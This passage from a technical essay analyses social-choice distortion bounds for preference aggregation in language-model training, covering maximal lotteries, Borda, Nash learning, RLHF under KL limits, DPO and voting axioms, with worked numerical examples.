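The steep line, with slope $S$, is tangent to the curve at $d = 0$. The shallow line, with slope $C$, joins the curve's value at $d = 0$ to its value at $d = 1$. The curve bends downwards for positive $d$, so it stays between the two lines. With β = 5 and $d = 0.2$, the shallow line gives a 60% chance of choosing $x$, the curve 73%, and the steep line 75%. For negative $d$ the picture is the mirror image.

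The lemma turns this into a statement about averages. Write $U(x)$ for the average utility of $x$. Then

$$C\,U(x) - S\,U(y) \;\le\; p(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; S\,U(x) - C\,U(y).$$

The right-hand inequality follows from showing that each person's excess is at most $S\,u(x) - C\,u(y)$, then averaging over everyone. If a person prefers $x$, their excess is at most $S(u(x) - u(y))$. Replacing $S$ with the smaller $C$ in front of $u(y)$ cannot lower this bound, because $u(y)$ is not negative. If they prefer $y$, their excess is at most $C(u(x) - u(y))$, and replacing $C$ with $S$ in front of $u(x)$ likewise cannot lower the bound. Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the left-hand inequality.

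The ratio of the two slopes appears in every bound that follows:

$$D(\beta) = \frac{S}{C} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

For large β it is close to β/2.

### The bound for maximal lotteries

Let $\pi$ be the mixture of answers that maximal lotteries returns. Such a mixture always exists because the underlying game is symmetric and zero-sum, so each player has a strategy that never loses on average.

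Let $o$ be the answer with the highest average utility. A rival could always play $o$, so an answer drawn from $\pi$ must win at least half of its comparisons with $o$ on average. By the lemma,

$$0 \;\le\; \text{average of } p(x \succ o) - \tfrac12 \text{ over } x \text{ drawn from } \pi \;\le\; S\,U(\pi) - C\,U(o).$$

Rearranging gives $U(o)/U(\pi) \le S/C = D(\beta)$.

The bound does not depend on the number of answers, whereas with exact rankings the loss had to grow with the length of the list, even when everyone's utilities summed to 1. It also does not depend on which pairs came up most often, because the rule uses only the win share within each pair. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a proposed alternative to RLHF, is equivalent to maximal lotteries when there is no KL limit, so it has the same guarantee. The guarantee also holds with a KL limit.

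Maximal lotteries had unbounded distortion with exact rankings because of cases like the one where everybody ranked a worthless option $w$ second. Noise in the comparisons removes this problem. Suppose again that each third of the population values only its own favourite, $a$, $b$ or $c$. When people compare $w$ with $a$, the supporters of $a$ nearly always choose $a$, and everyone else chooses at random because both are worth nothing to them. At β = 5, $a$ wins 66% of these comparisons, whereas under exact rankings it lost by two to one.

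### The bounds for Borda

A maximal lottery must at least tie with the best answer in a direct comparison. The Borda count doesn't require this of its winner, because it scores each answer against the whole set of answers. The proof for Borda therefore has to compare the winner with the whole set and then the whole set with the best answer, losing a factor of $D(\beta)$ in each step.

Let $w$ be the Borda winner, and let $\bar{U}$ be the average utility of a random opponent. Applying the lemma to $w$ and $o$ and averaging over opponents gives

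$$\mathrm{Borda}(w) - \tfrac12 \le S\,U(w) - C\,\bar{U}, \qquad \mathrm{Borda}(o) - \tfrac12 \ge C\,U(o) - S\,\bar{U}.$$

An answer's Borda score here is its average win share. These scores average one half when weighted by how often each answer comes up, so the winner's score is at least one half. The left-hand inequality then gives $\bar{U} \le D(\beta)\,U(w)$, so the average utility is at most $D(\beta)$ times the winner's utility.

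The winner's score is also at least that of $o$. Combining the two inequalities gives

$$C\,U(o) \;\le\; S\,U(w) + (S - C)\,\bar{U}.$$

Substituting the bound on $\bar{U}$ turns the right side into $S\,D(\beta)\,U(w)$, and dividing by $C$ gives $U(o) \le D(\beta)^2\,U(w)$.

This guarantee might be too pessimistic, because a better proof could avoid incurring the same loss twice. Even so, Gölz and colleagues show that Borda is strictly worse than maximal lotteries at every β, and that its distortion is at least close to β when β is large. The following example uses their construction with β = 10 and other numbers chosen for convenience.

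| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.76% | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.31% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 90.93% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.076 | 0.048 | 0.0095 |

Both $a$ and $c$ tie with $b$. If the largest group values $c$ slightly more, $c$ narrowly beats $b$. Then, when nearly every comparison is against $b$, $c$ has the highest Borda score, although $a$ is worth eight times as much. In a direct vote $a$ beats $c$ by 52% to 48%, but that comparison has little effect on either score. The same thing happens when all pairs are equally likely, if the list contains a great many copies of $b$.

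The table below gives the bounds at three noise levels. The column for Borda's lower bound uses the formula Gölz and colleagues derive from this construction.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Maximal lotteries: $D(\beta)$ | Borda: at least | Borda: at most $D(\beta)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 8.03 | 25 |

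At β = 10, Borda's true worst case could be anywhere between 8 and 25. Halpern and colleagues still report the same bounds in their 2026 survey.

As in the metric setting, a chain of at most two pairwise wins or ties leads from the Copeland winner to the best answer. By the argument for maximal lotteries, each step loses at most a factor of $D(\beta)$ in welfare, so Copeland's distortion is also at most $D(\beta)^2$. If there is a Condorcet winner, the distortion is at most $D(\beta)$.

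Gölz and colleagues apply the Borda bounds to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt and choose between the answers of two anonymous language models. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices, so its ranking is in effect a Borda ranking. The top model could serve a random visitor with a random prompt worse than some lower-ranked model does, by a factor that approaches β for consistent visitors. This is a worst-case result, not evidence that any particular leaderboard is wrong by that much.

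### Why less noise weakens the guarantee

In the table, the guarantees are worse for careful annotators than for careless ones. This is because a pooled rule can learn how strongly people feel only from how often they choose against their own preference, which careful annotators rarely do.

At β = 1, someone with a utility difference of 1 chooses the better answer 73% of the time, and someone with half that difference does so 62% of the time. These rates are 23 and 12 points above 50%, so the excess is almost proportional to the utility difference. At β = 10 the rates are 99.995% and 99.3%, so a strong preference and one half as strong produce nearly the same choices. As β grows without limit, the distortion becomes unbounded, as it is for exact rankings.

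The bounds assume unlimited data, and noise makes data less informative, so they don't imply that developers should look for careless annotators. If two answers differ by 0.2 in average utility, the win share moves by about 5 points at β = 1, and about 400 comparisons of the pair reduce the standard error to half that shift. At β = 0.1 the shift is half a point, and reducing the standard error to half of it takes about 40,000 comparisons. Gölz and colleagues also prove bounds for finite data, with an error term that grows as β shrinks and as the rarest answer becomes rarer.

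A higher β, meaning more consistent choices, doesn't necessarily hurt a given population. If people agree on which answer is best, it can only help. But the worst-case population does worse as β rises.

To estimate a realistic β, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a person would choose their least preferred answer over their most preferred one 1% of the time. This gives β ≈ 4.6 and a guarantee of 2.34 for maximal lotteries, which they regard as reasonable. The guarantee isn't very sensitive to this guess, because β grows with the logarithm of the odds. If people made this mistake 0.1% of the time, the guarantee would be 3.46.

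### Populations that no rule can tell apart

No rule can do better than maximal lotteries if each person gives only one comparison, though a better rule might exist if people give more. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population whose comparisons provide no usable signal. The example below shows such a population with β = 10.

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of every other answer |
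|---|---|---|
| 4.76% | 1 | 0 |
| 95.24% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.0476 | 0.0095 |

The small group chooses $a$ almost every time, which raises the win share of $a$ by about 2.4 points. The large group only slightly prefers the other answers, choosing $a$ 47.5% of the time, but it has so many people that it lowers the share by the same amount. Every comparison involving $a$ is therefore 50–50, even though $a$ is worth five times as much as any other answer. Comparisons between two other answers are also 50–50, because everyone values those answers equally.

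Now suppose there are 100 answers, and consider 100 populations, each with a different answer in the role of $a$. All of them produce the same data, a stream of fair coin flips, so a rule must use the same lottery for all of them. Any lottery gives some answer a probability of at most 1%. In the population where that answer is the valuable one, the rule's expected average utility is at most about 0.0099, and the best answer is worth 4.8 times as much. With more answers and a value below 0.01 for the large group, the ratio approaches $D(10)$, which is 5.0. The same construction works at any β, so no rule can guarantee a ratio below $D(\beta)$, and maximal lotteries achieves this bound.

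This depends on the list being long. If $a$ had a single rival, tossing a coin between them would lose a factor of only 1.67. A language model can produce any number of answers to a prompt, so the long list is the relevant case.

Pooling also hides how much people disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of statistical estimators cannot recover the variance of people's utility differences without information about who made each comparison.

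The guarantee for maximal lotteries also applies only to the average. If the rule in the example returned any answer except $a$, the small group would get nothing, and the theorem would still hold. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) starts from this limitation and examines whether one lottery can meet the bound for several overlapping groups at once.

### What several comparisons per person could add

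The coin-flip argument fails when people give more than one comparison each and the data record which comparisons came from the same person. Suppose each annotator in the example compares $a$ with two other answers, and the two choices are independent given the annotator's utilities. If everyone were indifferent, $a$ would win both comparisons 25% of the time. In the example it wins both 26.2% of the time, because members of the small group choose it twice. No other answer shows this pattern, so a rule could use it to distinguish $a$ from the rest.

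It could not yet determine whether $a$ is especially good. In a mirror-image population, 4.76% of people value everything except $a$ at 1, and the rest value only $a$, at 0.01. Here $a$ is worth a fifth as much as each other answer, but it again wins both comparisons 26.2% of the time. A rule that chose $a$ with probability 1/2 would lose a factor of 1.67 in either population, already much less than 5. A third comparison distinguishes the two populations, because $a$ wins all three 15.0% of the time when it is the better answer and 13.8% when it is the worse one.

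Borda and maximal lotteries cannot exploit this, because they use only the pooled win shares. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound of $D(\beta)$ still holds for a wide class of rules however many comparisons each person gives. If the other answers' value to the large group rises slightly, $a$ loses every pairwise vote, which makes it a Condorcet loser. Voting theorists usually want a rule to give a Condorcet loser no more than an equal share of the probability, but any rule that does so cannot favor $a$, even though it is the best answer.

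If each person repeated the same comparisons often enough, a developer could infer everyone's utility differences and average them. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how few repetitions are needed to rank options by average utility, and notes that even a platform with many comparisons may struggle to get repeated ones from the same user. People may also remember their earlier choice and repeat it. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model, in which case a repeated comparison adds no information.

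Halpern and colleagues describe less demanding options. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences, under mild further conditions. Asking people for the best of three answers can do the same under different assumptions. How long someone takes to choose may also show how strongly they feel. Each option depends on a structural assumption that the worst-case theorems don't need, but the data take little more effort to collect, and the gain in the example above is large.

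### How far the bounds depend on the assumptions

The model gives everyone the same β. In practice, some annotators read carefully and others click through, and it is impossible to tell from the pooled data whether a person is careful with a mild preference or careless with a strong one. Suppose that half the population has β = 10 and values $x$ at 0.1 and $y$ at 0, while the other half has β = 1 and values $x$ at 0 and $y$ at 0.5. Then $x$ wins 55% of the comparisons, although the average value of $y$ is five times that of $x$. The argument with two lines still works if β varies, but the steep slope now comes from the most consistent people and the shallow slope from the least consistent. If β can be anywhere between 1 and 10, the guarantee for maximal lotteries is 10.8, which is worse than if everyone had β = 10.

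Capping utilities at 1 limits how much anyone can have at stake. If some people's utilities went up to 10 at the same β, rescaling them to fit the range from 0 to 1 would multiply β by ten, and a guarantee of 5 would become 50. Users' stakes could plausibly differ this much on a serious medical question.

The proof of the lemma assumes that utilities are never negative, so it doesn't cover answers that leave someone worse off than a worthless answer would. Suppose that utilities run from −1 to 1 with β = 10. Shifting and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 doubles β to 20, and the guarantee becomes a factor of 10. If the best answer averages 0.6 on the original scale, it averages 0.8 on the new one, so maximal lotteries guarantees only a tenth of that, 0.08, which is −0.84 on the original scale. The theorem would therefore allow an answer that does serious harm on average, even though one averaging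 0.6 was available.

The exact shape of the logistic curve matters less. Siththaranjan and colleagues discuss a classical alternative in which people judge each answer with normally distributed error. If people again choose their least preferred answer over their favourite 1% of the time, the same argument gives 1.89 instead of 2.34. The argument does require choices to become steadily more random as the difference in utility shrinks. If people chose the answer they liked less 5% of the time, whatever the difference, a slight preference would count as much as a strong one, and distortion would be unbounded again. Something similar happens if people who hardly care about the content always choose the answer with the tidier formatting. This requirement seems the most fragile part of the model, because habits and written guidelines both make people consistent about things that matter little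 to them.

Each person's choices must also fit a single set of utilities. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers have observed cyclic preferences in human data, which no single set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce. The model of Gölz and colleagues allows such cycles in pooled data but not in one person's choices.

Finally, the model assumes that people choose what is best for themselves, but annotators often follow instructions instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained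 on the harmlessness half alone. The pooling is the same as before, but it combines judgments made under two different instructions, and the average of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score is not anybody's welfare. A bound on distortion would apply to these data only if the raters' choices also reflected how much they, or the eventual users, stood to gain.

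## Theorems for a model held close to its starting point

When nothing limits how far training can move the model, RLHF trains it to put all its probability on the top-scoring answer, so mistakes lower down the ranking are harmless. For this case, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* proves that Borda's distortion is at most $2D(\beta)$, which is close to β for large β, even if some answers are compared more often than others. At β = 10, this puts Borda's worst-case distortion between 8 and 10, whereas the earlier upper bound was 25.

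A KL limit can prevent training from making the top answer likely. If the reference model gives that answer once in a million times, a limit of $\log 2$ allows training to raise its probability to about 7%. The other 93% of the model's output has to come from lower in the ranking, so errors there begin to matter. The sizes of the scores matter too, because they determine whether it is better, within the limit, to favor a rare, excellent answer or a common, fairly good one. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that two utility functions that rank answers in the same order lead to the same trained model without a KL penalty, but generally not with one.

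### A best answer out of reach

Gölz and colleagues prove that under a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. The example below follows their construction with β = 10 and rounder numbers.

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |

The reference model answers $a$ and $b$ about half the time each and almost never answers $c$. In the comparison data, $c$ is common and $a$ and $b$ are rare, and nearly every comparison that involves $a$ or $b$ pairs it with $c$.

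Both $a$ and $b$ lose heavily to $c$. Out of 10,000 comparisons with $c$, $a$ wins 3.7 on average and $b$ wins 5.5. The majority prefers $c$ but occasionally chooses against its preference, which gives $a$ 1.2 of these wins and $b$ 0.5. The tiny minority gives $a$ the other 2.5 and $b$ the other 5, because it is indifferent between $a$ and $c$, and so chooses $a$ half the time, but almost always chooses $b$ over $c$.

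People choose $a$ over $b$ 73% of the time. A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot reproduce all three win shares, so it fits the pairs with the most data more closely. Once $c$ appears more than about 2,700 times as often as $a$ or $b$, the model scores $b$ above $a$.

Without a KL limit this error would do no harm, because $c$ has both the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the limit is $\log 2$ and $c$ is so rare that no permitted model can give it a noticeable probability. The model can then put all its probability on either $a$ or $b$. RLHF puts it on $b$, which has an average utility of 0.0005, although $a$'s is 200 times as high.

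The loss is exponential because a person who values $c$ at 1 and $b$ at 0 chooses $b$ with a probability of only about $e^{-\beta}$. A minority of roughly that size is enough to outweigh the majority's occasional choices. In the full proof, the minority's share is $10/(10+e^{\beta})$ and the majority values $a$ at $1/\beta$. The average utility of $b$ is then about $10e^{-\beta}$ and that of $a$ about $1/\beta$, so the ratio is

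$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{10\,\beta}.$$

This is 220 at β = 10 and 2.4 million at β = 20, but only 2.2 at β = 4.6, the value Gölz and colleagues consider realistic. Their numbers keep the proof simple but do not give the largest possible loss. If the majority barely values $a$ and the minority is only just large enough for $b$ to score higher, the ratio approaches $\sinh(\beta)/\beta$, which is 10.8 at β = 4.6.

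### How different the data have to be

One objection is that nobody would collect data like this, because annotators would have to spend nearly all their time on a kind of answer the model almost never gives. The table below shows how the loss in the example depends on how rare $c$ is in the reference model, when the limit is $\log 2$ and almost every comparison is against $c$.

| Probability of c in the reference model | Average utility under RLHF | Best permitted average | Ratio |
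|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.066 | 0.109 | 1.7 |
| $10^{-30}$ | 0.007 | 0.100 | 14 |
| $10^{-100}$ | 0.0005 | 0.100 | 200 |

If the starting model gives $c$ a probability of one in a billion, RLHF still raises it to nearly 4%, because $c$ scores so far above the others. That small chance of $c$ provides more than half of the average utility. The loss becomes very large only when $c$ is practically impossible under the starting model.

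A probability of $10^{-100}$ is not unusual for one exact answer, since a hundred words that each had a one-in-ten chance would be that unlikely. But in the proof, $c$ stands for a large group of interchangeable answers, and their combined probability has to be tiny. This could happen if the annotators compared answers from another source, in a style or language that the model being trained never uses.

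Developers have reason to avoid this mismatch. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common assumption that the best preference data are "on-policy", meaning that the answers come from the model in training. It also reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or off-the-shelf reward models, which may well have learned from comparisons of very different answers. Outsiders can hardly check how large the mismatch usually is because, according to the textbook, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

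Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparison data and the reference model match. There is reason to expect a better result. If $c$ were common in both, the trained model could move to $c$. If $c$ were rare in both, most of the informative comparisons would be between $a$ and $b$, and the reward model would correctly score $a$ above $b$.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues confirmed this for a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability in the reference model. In what they call a representative regime of KL strength, the distortion grows in proportion to $\beta B$, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant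 times $\beta$, and no method can improve on that rate of growth.

This is much milder than it may sound, because $B$ is a logarithm. If no answer is more than a thousand times likelier in one distribution than in the other, $B$ is 6.9, and for a factor of a million it is 13.8. The example suggests one way that clipping could help, since $a$ scores about 7.9 points below $c$ there, and $b$ about 7.5. If clipping raised any score more than five points below the top to exactly five below, $a$ and $b$ would tie, the model would keep giving each about half the time, and the loss would be a factor of 2 instead of 200.

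The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". This largely answers the fear that disagreement among annotators alone makes RLHF fail exponentially. The numbers are less reassuring. At β = 4.6, a millionfold mismatch makes $\beta B$ about 64, before any constants, while the guarantee for NLHF is 2.34 regardless of the mismatch.

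Matching the data to the model also makes sense when comparisons are scarce. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds on how far RLHF falls short of its own objective, and both depend on which pairs people compare. The ideal pairs depend on the final model, which doesn't exist yet when the pairs are chosen. The paper uses the reference model instead, because the KL penalty keeps the two models close.

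### Penalties and direct preference optimisation

The theorems above assume a hard limit on the model's distance from the reference, but they also apply to the penalty that developers usually use. The solution under a penalty is the best model at its distance from the reference or closer, since any better model in that range would also do better on the penalised objective. Conversely, every solution under a limit is also the solution for some penalty, so RLHF's bad cases under a limit also occur under a penalty.

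How bad they are depends on $\lambda$. In the example, if the model cannot answer $c$, setting $\lambda = 1$ moves it only from an even split to 59% $b$ and 41% $a$. The best model at the same distance from the starting point would reverse these shares and give 1.5 times the welfare. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the model answers $b$ 98% of the time, and the best model would give 36 times the welfare.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) never fits a separate reward model, but it has the same worst cases. Its loss depends on how much more likely each answer has become relative to the reference model. If we define an implied reward

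$$\hat r(x) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

then DPO's loss, written in terms of $\hat r$, is exactly the loss used to fit a reward model. The minimising reward is therefore the same, and solving for $\pi$ gives the same trained model as RLHF with penalty $\lambda$. DPO would also choose $b$.

This argument assumes that the model can give any distribution of answers to each prompt. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only under certain conditions. It notes that KL regularisation controls how far the model moves overall but does not prevent the log-ratio between two particular answers from changing sign. A real DPO model could therefore behave better or worse than its RLHF counterpart.

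### Why Nash learning keeps its guarantee

Under a KL limit, both players in the game behind NLHF must choose a model within the limit, and the proof for maximal lotteries still holds. The NLHF solution at least ties with every model within the limit, including the one with the highest average utility, so its distortion is still at most $D(\beta)$.

In the example, a model that always answered $a$ is also permitted, and it would beat one that always answered $b$ by 73% to 27%. NLHF therefore chooses $a$, with no loss. This holds however rarely annotators compared $a$ with $b$, provided there are enough comparisons to estimate the win share.

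The proof for NLHF assumes only that the permitted set is closed and that any mixture of two permitted models is also permitted. The guarantee therefore also holds for other measures of distance, such as $\chi^2$ divergence.

With a penalty instead of a limit, the guarantee compares NLHF's output with all models that are no further from the reference than that output is. This guarantee is weaker than it may appear. Gölz and colleagues point out that a method that always returned the reference model unchanged would have a perfect distortion of 1 under this benchmark. A heavily penalised model could likewise meet the guarantee while hardly improving on the reference.

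### When the choice of one answer depends on the other

So far, the two answers in each comparison have been drawn independently from the same distribution. If the choice of one can depend on the other, no function of β bounds RLHF's distortion, even without a KL limit. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a chain of answers in which each is worse than the one before it but narrowly beats it. These are the first four answers when β = 5 and the population is three equal groups.

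| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Win share against the previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| $a_3$ | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| $a_4$ | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

Each step takes all the utility from the group that likes the current answer most and gives each of the other two groups slightly less than half of that amount. Total utility falls, but the new answer still wins because the logistic curve flattens, so one large loss changes the win share less than two gains of nearly half its size do together. The chain can continue indefinitely, and average utility approaches zero.

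If almost every comparison is between neighbours in the chain, the best-fitting scores rise from each answer to the next, and RLHF selects the last answer, which is the worst. Comparing non-neighbours directly would reveal the problem early, since $a_1$ beats $a_4$ 56% of the time, but such comparisons are too rare to affect the fit. NLHF's guarantee still holds.

This matters for Chatbot Arena, which fits the same kind of scores to visitors' votes. The site adaptively shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues find this concerning because, for some ways of choosing pairs of models, the top-ranked model could be worse than another by an unbounded factor.

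If the site drew the two models independently, Borda's bound of $2D(\beta)$ would still apply, no matter how much more often some models were shown than others. The danger arises when the choice of one model depends on the other, for example when the site matches models with neighbouring ranks, as in the chain. It also requires visitors' preferences to form a long chain of this kind, which the theorem gives no reason to expect. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether adaptive sampling biases real leaderboards and whether maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule would be more robust. A leaderboard's operators could guard against the problem by collecting a fair number of votes on every pair, including pairs far apart in the ranking.

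### What Nash learning costs

Despite its better guarantees, NLHF has not become the standard method. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) says its main drawback is that it requires solving a min-max problem, while RLHF requires a simpler minimisation. In NLHF the language model trains against an opponent that improves at the same time, whereas in RLHF it only has to score well on a fixed reward model.

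NLHF also replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. Scoring ten answers with a reward model takes ten evaluations, while comparing every pair with a preference model takes 45. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the solution has to be a mixture of answers when no single answer has majority support against all others. In that case, developers cannot look for one best answer per prompt.

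The extra effort can raise the win rate. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports an experiment in which a version of NLHF had a win rate of 59.8% against the same model trained with RLHF on a text summarisation task. But NLHF trains for win rate, and the distortion theorems show that a higher win rate need not mean higher average utility.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data, because it needs reliable win shares for every pair that matters, and 100 answers form 4,950 pairs. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* analyses an algorithm that has the same aim as NLHF when it treats the whole population as one group. If pairs are drawn uniformly at random, the number of comparisons in the paper's bound is proportional to the number of pairs, which is 4,950 in this example. If one answer comes from the current model and the other is drawn at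 random from the rest, that factor falls to 99, because annotators spend less time on answers that the model is unlikely to give.

Even then, for one prompt with 100 possible answers, a KL limit of $\log 2$ and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 4 million comparisons to ensure that no permitted rival wins by more than 55% to 45%. At β = 4.6, that margin could reduce average utility by up to 0.04, on top of the distortion. With pairs drawn at random, the bound requires about 200 million comparisons.

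These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so an actual system might need far fewer. They are still far beyond what real datasets provide, because those datasets spread their comparisons over tens of thousands of prompts. A preference model therefore has to generalise from one prompt to another, and the theorems do not cover the resulting errors.

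## Tests of pooling rules against voting axioms

Distortion depends on utilities that nobody observes, so every bound on it requires assumptions about them. Social choice theorists also judge voting rules without using utilities, by checking whether a rule satisfies certain principles, called axioms, for every possible set of ballots. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that this approach suits preference training when people disagree because their values differ. In that case there is no shared truth for a statistical fit to recover.

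### What the axioms require

- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- Majority consistency: if more than half of the annotators rank an answer first, the rule ranks it first.
- Condorcet consistency: if there is a Condorcet winner, the rule ranks it first.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the rule returns that ranking.
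- Robustness to near-duplicates: adding an answer almost identical to an existing one hardly changes any answer's score.

An answer that most annotators rank first beats every other answer head-to-head, so Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency. Pareto optimality is the least demanding of the five axioms, and every standard voting rule satisfies it when free to return any ranking.

### Five annotators and two possible best answers

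Three of the five annotators from the opening example rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A is the majority's first choice and the Condorcet winner, and the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. All three axioms about majorities therefore require A to come first.

The Borda count and a reward model that can give each answer any score both put B first instead, so they fail all three axioms. They do satisfy Pareto optimality, because they rank B above C, the only order all five annotators agree on. If C were not on the list, A would beat B by three to two and come first.

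Putting B first may still be right if the standard is average utility. Let $g$ be the average amount by which the three annotators prefer A to B, and $h$ the average amount by which the other two prefer B to A. A has the higher average utility exactly when $3g > 2h$. The opening example had two cases with the same rankings. B was better in the case where the three valued it almost as much as A, and A was better in the case where they valued B little and the other two hardly cared. The majority axioms put A first in both cases and Borda puts B first in both, so each is wrong in one case.

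### Rewards that are linear in features

A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so a change that corrects one answer's score also alters others. Ge and colleagues study a simple version of this, which they call linear social choice. A vector $x$ represents each answer, and the reward is a weighted sum of its entries, $r(x) = \theta \cdot x$. Each annotator also ranks answers by a weighted sum, using their own weights. The developer sees a complete, error-free ranking from every annotator and has to choose one $\theta$.

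Ge and colleagues prove that the standard maximum-likelihood fit can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency in this setting, even with such good data. The fit can therefore score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The same violations can occur with a broad class of other convex loss functions.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens with a single annotator. The numbers below follow their construction. The annotator's weights are (0.5, 1), and the three answers are $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 0)$ and $c = (-0.1, 0.1)$. The annotator values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so prefers $c$ to $b$. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, the best weights are about (0.998, 0.055), which give scores of 1.00, 0 and −0.09. The fit therefore reverses the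 annotator's ranking of $b$ and $c$. Putting nearly all the weight on the first feature widens the gap between $a$ and the other two answers, which improves two comparisons a lot. It also puts $b$ and $c$ in the wrong order, but these two answers are so close together that the error hardly affects the loss.

Without the limit on the weights, the fit could rank all three answers correctly. But disagreement among annotators also keeps the best-fitting weights small, because when some people prefer $x$ to $y$ and others prefer $y$ to $x$, a large gap between the two scores fits one side's comparisons very badly.

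In Ge and colleagues' counterexample, two groups rank $a = (2, 1)$, $b = (1, 1)$ and $c = (0, 0)$ in opposite orders, and the larger group prefers $a$. The best fit spaces the three scores evenly, which it can do only by giving the second feature no weight. The counterexample then adds a near-copy of each answer. The copy of $c$ loses a little of the first feature and gains twice that amount of the second. The larger group prefers this copy to $c$ because it values the second feature, and the smaller group prefers it because it dislikes the first. If the copies are close enough to the originals, the fit still gives the second feature almost no weight and ranks the copy of $c$ below $c$.

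Pareto optimality can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards. Two features and three annotators are enough for it to fail. However, their counterexample for polynomials of degree $d$ needs $d(d+1)+2$ answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For any given dataset, a model flexible enough to score each answer freely would satisfy Pareto optimality. The theorems therefore do not show how often a large reward model gets unanimous comparisons wrong.

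Pareto optimality applies only where all voters prefer the same answer, which is rare among many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reward model that violates it then gives a higher score to an answer that is worse on every principle. They also show that a linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality, under suitable assumptions, if the comparisons are chosen so that the differences between answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. No group of long or common comparisons then dominates the fit, although the fit can still violate pairwise majority consistency.

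Ge and colleagues propose replacing the fit with a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The rule chooses among rankings that some $\theta$ can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the answers that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most pairwise majority wins, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The rule satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency and pairwise majority consistency, at least when some $\theta$ can produce the ranking that the majorities require. The winner also still wins if it moves up in an annotator's ranking.

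The rule needs only the majority's choice on each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings. It needs the list because, as Ge and colleagues prove, every linear rule that uses only majority choices violates Pareto optimality. But unanimity is hard to establish from a sample, because a single dissenter outside the sample would break it. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not claim that the rule trains better models.

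### One label for each pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the way developers collect data explains why RLHF works well in practice even though the standard fit fails so many axioms. Developers usually pay only one person to label each comparison, because paying two would double the cost.

Their theorem assumes that every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Every win share is then either 0 or 1. The fitted ranking orders answers by their total wins, and an answer's total wins are now the number of other answers it beats, which is its Copeland score. The fit therefore satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

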